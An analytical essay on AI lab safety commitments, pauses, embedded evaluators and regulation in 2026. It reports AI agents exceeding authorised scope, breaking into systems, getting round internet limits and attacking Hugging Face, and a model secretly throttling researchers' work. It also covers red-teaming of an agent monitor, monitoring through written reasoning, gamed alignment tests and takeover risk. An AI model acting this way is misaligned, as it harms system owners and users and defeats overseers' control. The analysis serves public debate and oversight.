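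Amodei's demands have grown considerably since January. By November he wanted a legal speed limit on AI systems that help to build their successors, though he still rejected a pause. He can consistently say that the evidence changed, since he had objected to extreme measures without evidence. But he also wrote in June that governments were at least a year behind the technology. Laws take time to write, and a legislator who followed his advice in January would have had little reason to start on the law he wanted by November.

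## Has any company given up much for safety, and can one slow down alone?

Congress has not passed the kind of law Amodei wants, so for now any restraint has to come mainly from the companies. In October 2026, Amodei and Nathan Calvin argued in public about how much restraint Anthropic had shown.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done that he thought contradicted its warnings. The table groups them by Amodei's answer, as Mowshowitz summarises it.

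| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team, $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on computing for AI research, and Claude leading 26% of research tasks | Ordinary business that predates his call for pacing |
| Dropping the pause commitment, and writing a weaker framework for legal compliance | Anthropic needs the flexibility |
| The letter to Congress about Claude's break-ins, the leaked draft bill, and the remark that "you can't do safety from second place" | Anthropic could have handled these better |

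Anthropic made the remark about second place after the White House Accord. The remark is hard to reconcile with Amodei's later concession that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

Amodei agreed that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. He listed choices from the same year in which he said Anthropic had given up a good deal: supporting SB 53, publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*, putting strict biological safeguards on its models, delaying Mythos, refusing some military uses of Claude, backing controls on chip exports, turning away Chinese-owned customers, publishing detailed safety reports, and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He believes these "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

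Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot and doesn't think any of its choices was a scheme. But he thinks that in several cases Anthropic had to act as it did for other legitimate reasons, some of which weren't obvious to the public.

The two lists are hard to compare because Calvin's first four complaints are about how fast Anthropic is moving, while most of Amodei's examples are decisions that lost the company money or goodwill without slowing its research. A company could make sacrifices like these and still speed up the race.

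### What did the sacrifices cost?

Anthropic's delay of Mythos comes closest to answering Calvin, because it kept a frontier model off the market. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Amodei counts the delay from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the software blog Tech Trenches, quotes him as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of it.

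That estimate is Amodei's own, and some of the time before April may have gone on testing that any release would have needed. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to wait, since a model that broke into its customers' systems would have severely damaged its business. But a less careful company might have taken the risk, and four months is a long time when the leading American labs are so closely matched.

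A delayed release doesn't have to delay research, however, because the company can keep using the model internally. According to Freedom Bunker, people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said in November that both companies were holding unreleased models far more capable than any they had sold. Withholding such models protects the public from misuse but does little to slow recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the labs.

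Amodei defends the biological safeguards by citing worrying results in trials of how much the models help people with dangerous biology, and possible attempts at misuse that Anthropic blocked. These safeguards use computing power and annoy legitimate users. But OpenAI also requires safeguards for models it rates High in biology, so Anthropic's sacrifice is only the extra burden of being stricter than its rivals, and nobody has published a figure for that.

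Customers can also leave when safeguards get in their way. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* reports that AI researchers discovered Fable 5 was secretly throttling their work, and that Anthropic responded by making the throttling visible. The magazine argues that such limits drive security researchers to open models.

Refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies costs Anthropic sales, but it may also protect its business. Anthropic accuses rivals of distillation, or training their own models on Claude's answers, which is harder to do without an account. Wilcox (2026) argues in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, published in *The Blaze*, that Anthropic's campaigns against chip exports and open models serve a business that depends on keeping its own models closed and expensive.

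Wilcox's point makes the refusal weaker evidence of sacrifice, but it doesn't show that the security concern is false. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) looked at a similar charge from David Sacks and concluded that Amodei and Jack Clark "aren't faking it". He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thought their sincerity made things worse, because a company that worries about AI and builds it anyway "makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

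### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's interests and principles conflicted more clearly in its dispute with the Pentagon. In the summer of 2025, the company signed a $200 million contract to supply Claude to the American military. It insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. By late February 2026, Trump administration officials were reportedly threatening to end the relationship over these restrictions, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point*. The newsletter *ai 157 burn the boats* described the Pentagon as about to use one of two extreme options against the company.

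Anthropic held to its limits. The Pentagon blacklisted it, and Anthropic sued the government. Tech Trenches' *I Was Wrong About Anthropic* puts the company's annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, so the contract was worth only about 2% of a year's sales. The greater risk was a long fight with a government that can restrict Anthropic's products, as the White House did with two Claude models in June. The dispute also brought Anthropic some customers. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store, and ChatGPT uninstalls rose by 295%.

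Other critics object that Anthropic accepts too much military work. Tech Trenches reports that US forces used Claude to analyse intelligence and simulate battles when the United States began an operation against Iran on 28 February. They used it through a system built by the data company Palantir, which the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, reportedly confirmed in testimony was in active use. The same post says the operation covered more than a thousand targets in its first 24 hours, but that doesn't establish what part Claude played in choosing them.

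If these reports are right, they don't show that Anthropic broke its own limits, because analysing intelligence for human commanders is neither mass surveillance nor the use of an autonomous weapon. But the reports show how narrow those limits are, and people who admired the refusal may have thought Anthropic had refused much more.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* lists Anthropic's work with the Pentagon and Palantir among the compromises that commercial pressure has forced on the company. Mrinank Sharma, the researcher who left, wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". But the list of compromises is The Decoder's, and his quoted remarks don't mention the military.

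The dispute also bears on whether a company can act alone. If Anthropic refuses to supply a surveillance tool, the Pentagon may buy one from a rival. Anthropic didn't treat this as a reason to give way, so it evidently thinks some limits are worth keeping even if competitors don't keep them. Yet in the same week it dropped its pause commitment, and Jared Kaplan explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The two positions are compatible, because a company that refuses one use loses one customer, while a company that pauses for a long time could lose its place at the frontier.

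### The slowdowns of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work in the second half of 2026. *Path to Astra* details OpenAI's August pause. The Associated Press covered the September pause, and Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report about GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic announced its August measures in a post on August 31.

| What the company stopped | When and for how long | Trigger | What continued |
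|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Astra's release began on 3 September |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Claude's break-ins during tests | Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September |
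| OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | From late September, until it had more safeguards | Agents that got round internet limits or probed government websites | GPT-6 Sol had come out on 22 September |
| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved, as reported on 28 September | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market |
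| Anthropic: pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November |
| Anthropic: use of each new frontier model in research on later ones | 14 days per model, announced on 30 November | Fear of runaway self-improvement | Safety work, and research with older models |

OpenAI mostly slowed down in response to something that had already gone wrong. Its most impressive slowdown was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI gave up a planned product after its own tests, before the public had seen any harm from it. OpenAI gave up less with the two-week pause in August, and Astra still reached customers within days of the end of the longer hold.

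Anthropic's latest measures are unusual because no accident forced them. A Reuters report published by Global News, *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, confirms the six-week delay and the 14-day wait. Amodei said the delay had let Anthropic move more people into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He will extend it if he isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic is also holding back general release of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at catching misuse.

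Anthropic told investors in October that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. The blogger believes the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to continue.

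Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. The rise is poor evidence that investors like caution, because MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy it.

The 14-day wait delays research by much less than 14 days, because Anthropic's researchers can still use the previous model. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last one did, the researchers do 14 days' work at the old pace during the wait, instead of 16.8. With the new model, they can make up the missing 2.8 days' work in a little over two days. Amodei's main aim, however, is to stop a model from starting on its successor before people have had time to study it. Two weeks gives them some time, though much less than he wants Congress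 to require.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In the September essay that The Indian Express summarises, Amodei wrote that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models became critically capable, and they spent it on alignment. He doesn't claim that a few weeks will make AI safe. Researchers would also have more time to test models and to work out what happens inside them.

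He said his view had hardened because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months, more powerful agents that behaved like this could build lasting networks of hijacked computers, called botnets, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

In November METR added evidence for the first of these worries. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay once did, while safety researchers gain only six weeks unless AI speeds up their work too.

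Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown of a year or two would erase their lead. He therefore wants other companies and countries to slow down as well, and argues that American companies shouldn't slow down alone if Chinese labs are free to continue. He wants to widen the lead through chip controls and stronger protection against theft, and believes that doing so over three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate limits.

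This plan depends on a lead that would take three to five years to build, which is too late to help if dangerous agents arrive within a year. Amodei proposes starting with narrower agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons. Those could come sooner, but they wouldn't provide the extra year or two that his argument depends on.

Clark reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 AI lab employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter to ask the US government to help them pace AI progress. The signatories include senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Petitioning the government makes sense if they believe that no company can solve the problem alone. The letter also means that outsiders who ask for a slowdown have some support inside the labs.

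### Too little, pointless or harmful?

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares says he thinks Anthropic's leaders are doing far too little, given what they say they believe. He isn't sure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

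That is a demanding test, and it applies to what leaders tell the public as well as to what they build. Soares describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to Jacob Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. The closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, had just put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Someone could honestly describe a 10% chance that way, but viewers would hardly learn from it that the risk was a reason to change the world's course.

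The November essay, which appeared 11 days after Soares's post, partly meets his test because it calls for laws that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. Soares could still reply that Amodei says a pause is infeasible while doing little to make one feasible.

Others doubt that pacing means much while companies keep releasing models. Freedom Bunker notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. A Google manager said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", and Google then released four Gemini 4 models. In China, Moonshot AI published a model on 4 November that scored within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index.

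Anthropic was releasing models too. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* covers Fable 5.2 and METR's report on faster research as news from the same week. After that report, the researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Dianne Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic, defended the company's releases by telling CNBC that "we called for pacing, not pausing", which matches what Amodei wrote. But if releases, revenue and the share of research done by AI all keep growing, outsiders need another way to tell what the company has slowed down. So far they have little more than Anthropic's account of one training run.

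Some people oppose any slowdown. President Trump dismissed the September call by saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Mark Zuckerberg told the labs to police themselves without asking permission or forming a cartel. According to Freedom Bunker, David Sacks said Amodei should not be in charge of Anthropic if he sincerely thinks its technology might wipe people out. Soares and Coxon make a similar point about the mismatch between belief and conduct, but they see it as a reason to stop the work rather than, as Sacks does, to distrust the warning.

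The objection about winning assumes that the winner can control what it builds. Zuckerberg's more practical objection is that competing companies that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. This is one reason Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support.

### Is a lone pause futile?

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it predicted that if one developer stopped alone, less careful rivals would set the pace and the developer could no longer do useful safety research. Futurism quoted both predictions.

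Two cases support the first prediction. In the summer of 2022, Amodei chose not to release the first Claude, partly to avoid starting a race. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, that the race began anyway, and that Amodei's decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei suspected the decision was right but said it was "not totally clear-cut". In 2026, Google kept releasing models while OpenAI and Anthropic held some back.

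The second prediction looks wrong for short pauses. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Amodei delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 while his staff spent almost a week testing whether it could help to make biological weapons. He was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, and he called the decision painful, but the company suffered no lasting loss. It then held Mythos back for up to four months in 2026 and still had the largest share sale on record that November. OpenAI stopped some of its training in August and launched its strongest model in September. None of these delays pushed a company out of frontier research, though they are weak evidence about the effects of a year-long pause.

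Some benefits of a pause also don't depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic spends six weeks making its model harder to steal, the model is better protected even if Google never slows down. In the earlier example of five companies that each carry a 1% risk of losing control of a model, one company that halves its own risk lowers the total modestly, from about 4.9% to about 4.4%. The gain is smaller for misuse, because a criminal whom one company turns away can try another.

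A company gives up more by pausing for longer, and some people think a careful company should save a long pause for the most dangerous moment. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this case in an essay against what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz writes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts it will happen. His fallback is for companies that care about alignment to build up a lead, then use it for safety work just before AI becomes superintelligent. If they stop now, he argues, they will have no lead to use. He gives a very well executed version of the plan at least a 90% chance of working.

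Mowshowitz agrees that stopping unilaterally could hurt this fallback, especially if everyone who worries about alignment did it. But he disagrees about smaller steps such as individual resignations, which he thinks have raised awareness and made a global pause more likely, and may even help the fallback. He also rejects the argument that it is fine to build something dangerous because someone else would build it otherwise.

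The fallback is to build a lead and use it to pause later, but Anthropic's lead may be small. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) infers from the company's behaviour that it is roughly following this plan, and expects its lead to be less than a month when it needs to pause. If that is right, a six-week pause would leave Anthropic at least two weeks behind. Amodei denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But a company that planned to pause later would also need to stay ahead, so it might behave much like one that was rushing.

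Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* that the fallback amounts to the same plan as openly racing to dominate others, since in both cases people who believe they are the good guys hurry to build powerful AI first. Any company or country can reason this way about itself. If they all do, they all speed up, and each treats the others' speed as a reason not to pause yet.

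A visible pause could interrupt that pattern if rivals wanted to slow down and were waiting for someone to go first. Altman has said he agrees that frontier development needs to be paced, and OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work within a few months of each other. Anthropic announced its latest delay at the end of November, so it is too early to know whether others will match it. They would have more reason to if they could confirm that Anthropic had not begun the training run.

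## What could make safety promises checkable and binding?

Almost nobody in this dispute wants AI companies to regulate themselves. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which Mowshowitz quotes with approval. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on RSP 3.0, had hoped from the start that such policies would lead to laws. Most critics want binding rules too. The participants disagree about who should check the companies, what the checkers should see, and what should happen to a company that breaks its commitments.

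| Remedy | Who checks | What they can see | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders whom the company chooses | Most internal systems | A critical report |
| White House Accord | Auditors or evaluators whom the company chooses | Whatever the company agrees to show | No legal penalty |
| California and New York laws | State officials | Published documents and incident reports | Fines in the low millions of dollars |
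| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Documents and, on request, the model | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or an order to withdraw the model |
| The lawsuit of November 2026 | A judge | Evidence that the two sides produce | Punishment for defying a court order, if the judge grants one |
| Amodei's proposed law | An agency or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | Internal and released models | The government could block training or release |
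| An international halt | Inspectors acting for several governments | AI chips and data centres | Sanctions or force |

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In September Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

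METR is allowed to publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto these findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the August Risk Report's section on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

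Even METR sees less than some employees do, because Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, though the company says it will generally try to share such details when a risk assessment really needs them. This exception could matter a great deal if, for example, Anthropic built a model that did more of its reasoning without writing it down. Evaluators would need to know, because they rely on the written reasoning to monitor the model.

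The fear of leaks has some basis. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but writes that it "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide.

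The team's six people also can't read everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs supports the arrangement but expects the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that those banks get whole teams, which follow procedures developed over decades.

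Bank examiners also work for the government, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that they give it free access to their models. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, has closer ties to the company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but the partnership still gives it an obvious reason not to offend Anthropic.

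In October, when Tom's Hardware reported on Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, OpenAI had not presented one of its own. Later that month, METR published the results of a narrower project. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### What access can and can't establish

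METR's November study of the pace of research at Anthropic shows that access can reveal what nobody could have discovered from a public report alone. The study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but it raised the same issues. METR's researchers read both the public and private versions of the August Risk Report and, according to KSL, concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

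But readers can't check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the twofold speed-up METR estimated could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR admits the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them. Readers at least know that evidence is missing, because METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

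Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can't certify that a company has met a standard if nobody knows what the standard should be. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

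Cotra's objection applies much less to plain statements of fact than to judgements such as "the risk is low". An evaluator with access to internal logs could confirm that Anthropic waited 14 days before using a new model for research, or could have noticed that its biological-weapons classifiers weren't running on contractors' conversations. Companies could therefore make many of their promises checkable now by wording them as factual statements about what they will do. But an evaluator who finds a broken promise can still only publish a report.

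### What the laws add

Governments can impose penalties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for all general-purpose models, and the table lists only its extra duties for the most powerful ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
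| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
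| EU AI Act | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The European maximum would be about $2 billion for a company earning $67 billion a year, which is enough to influence a launch decision.

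A more serious weakness of the state laws is that they mainly enforce what a company has chosen to promise. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it sets thresholds, tests its models and applies safeguards, but doesn't say where the thresholds should be or how good the safeguards must be. Suppose one company promises that three outside teams will attack each new model for two weeks before release, and another promises "appropriate testing". If both release a model after a single team has tested it for a week, the first company risks a fine for breaking its framework, but the second can argue that its testing was appropriate.

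The first company's lawyers would probably advise it to make its next promise vaguer, and SB 53 lets it do so if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex relied on wording that the company itself called ambiguous. Anthropic has kept its Frontier Compliance Framework separate from the more ambitious RSP. Mowshowitz doubts that lawmakers could specify a risk report that would be hard for a company such as xAI or Meta to game.

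These laws still have some value. SB 53 forbids companies to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects employees who report dangers, and gives the state information that companies would otherwise only provide voluntarily. To keep companies from benefiting from vague promises, legislators would need to set minimum standards that apply regardless of what is in a company's framework.

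The AI Act comes closer to doing this, because the law itself requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act. The Commission can judge a company's measures inadequate even if the company fully followed its own framework. But the Commission has to decide what counts as adequate, so Cotra's problem applies here too. It gained the power to impose fines only a few months ago.

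### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no penalties and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

The Accord covers outside auditors, whom SB 53 doesn't require. If the signatories all appoint good auditors and let them publish, the Accord could achieve more than a weak law. But a company that appoints an auditor that won't challenge it, or drops out, risks only embarrassment. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed such initiatives but argued that one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public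 at risk.

Companies would also find it hard to use a voluntary agreement to slow AI development, because American competition law forbids rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A shared promise to hire auditors is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but a shared promise to delay new products looks much more like a cartel, even if the motive is safety. A statute would largely avoid this problem because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

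### Asking a judge to stop five companies

Some campaigners have gone to court rather than wait for legislators. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* names the plaintiffs as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

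The nonprofit groups are suing under Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition, including unlawful and unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are violating the state's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The alleged nuisance includes possible future harm as well as past incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

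On this theory, the non-profits use the companies' warnings as evidence and don't have to show that any company broke a safety promise. The complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, alleges that the defendants know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". It also cites a California law that bars a developer from defending itself by saying its AI acted autonomously.

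A private plaintiff can sue under Section 17200 only if it has lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers the companies created. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes sue on that basis, but the companies will probably contest the groups' claim.

The non-profits want an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any AI system more capable than each company's current best. A judge would need a way to compare capabilities and would need to decide whether "current best" includes unreleased models. If it does, companies that reportedly use much stronger systems internally could start selling them. The order also wouldn't bind Chinese labs or any American company not named in the suit.

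The case is at an early stage, and a judge may hesitate to freeze an industry that Congress has chosen not to regulate. Florida has requested a court order that would be easier to supervise. It would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion is pending. Eight other states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. If nobody can yet prove alignment, that would be an indefinite ban.

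### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants Congress to set the rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, summarise the five principles he proposed on 30 November:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks before they train a powerful model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
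2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one.
5. Companies could not train or deploy increasingly capable models unless they met matching safety standards.

This would be far stricter than SB 53. The government would judge safety itself instead of enforcing the company's own framework, and it could act before any harm occurred. Amodei would keep companies' existing liability for harm, but doesn't think it is enough alone. The November lawsuit cites Anthropic's statement that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

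Amodei compares the waiting period to a "control rod" in a nuclear reactor. With a 90-day wait, new models could help build their successors at most about four times a year, however fast the AI systems worked. The limit would be six times a year with a 60-day wait, and 26 with the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself. Freedom Bunker notes that Amodei's plan would allow a qualified agency to extend the wait.

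The waiting period limits how often the loop repeats, but not how much each cycle adds. If every new model doubled the speed of research, four cycles would still multiply it by 16 in a year. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, similarly objects in Common Dreams that nothing Amodei proposes "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". That is a fair criticism of the waiting period, but Amodei's fifth principle could prevent such acceleration if the safety standards were strict enough.

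Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can write those standards. They argue that regulators who judge models one at a time will fail, because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Companies might then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". 80,000 Hours likes the logic of safety checkpoints, which delay a company only until it fixes the problem, but agrees that today's tests aren't good enough. It adds that a model that fails a checkpoint already exists, so somebody could steal it.

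80,000 Hours also considers a slowly rising limit on the computing power a company may use to train one model. Inspectors could check this more easily than they could check alignment, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips in large data centres. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. If their methods became three times as efficient every year, a company could stay under a fixed limit and still gain as much each year as it would from tripling its computing power.

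Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut models down. The same objection applies to any law that lets the government block a model, and the White House's shutdown of two Claude models in June suggests that unchecked use of this power is a real danger. But Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the agency that blocks a model to publish its reasons, and by providing the quick court review that Mowshowitz proposes. The complaint is therefore a better argument for limiting the power than for leaving it out of the law.

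Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up. According to InfoCom, Amodei would respond to that possibility by blocking shipments of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off Chinese users' remote access to data centres. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions anyway. Amodei estimates that lead at six to 12 months, so a rule that delays American labs by two or three months would use up only part of it, but repeated delays would add up.

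Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that a law has a better chance of passing under the new Democratic majority in Congress, though Trump could veto it. Charlie Bullock, who liked the essay but distrusts Anthropic's lobbying, proposes that somebody write the strong federal bill the essay describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

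### An enforced halt

Many critics think that no system of tests and waiting periods would be enough. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Sanders compared slowing down to easing off the gas while heading for a cliff, when the driver should brake.

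An American law wouldn't bind China, so Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call in their book for an international ban. Governments would monitor large concentrations of advanced chips and be prepared to destroy illegal data centres by force. Of the remedies in the first table, only this one could stop every developer at once. It would also give governments by far the most power, and could lead to war if a nuclear-armed country refused to comply.

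According to Scientific American, Anthropic has suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but gave few specifics. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such a treaty in 1987 and inspected each other's sites to check that the missiles were gone. The United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Inspectors could count missiles, but counting chips would not be enough to verify an AI treaty. Inspectors would also need to tell what the chips were doing, because a data centre looks much the same whether it is running an existing model or training a forbidden one.

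An enforced international halt would remove one of Amodei's three objections to a pause, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His other two, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would remain. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, he and many of his critics disagree mainly about whether such an agreement can be reached, and they could work together on ways to verify it. Otherwise, they disagree about whether AI can be built safely at all, which an inspection system wouldn't settle.
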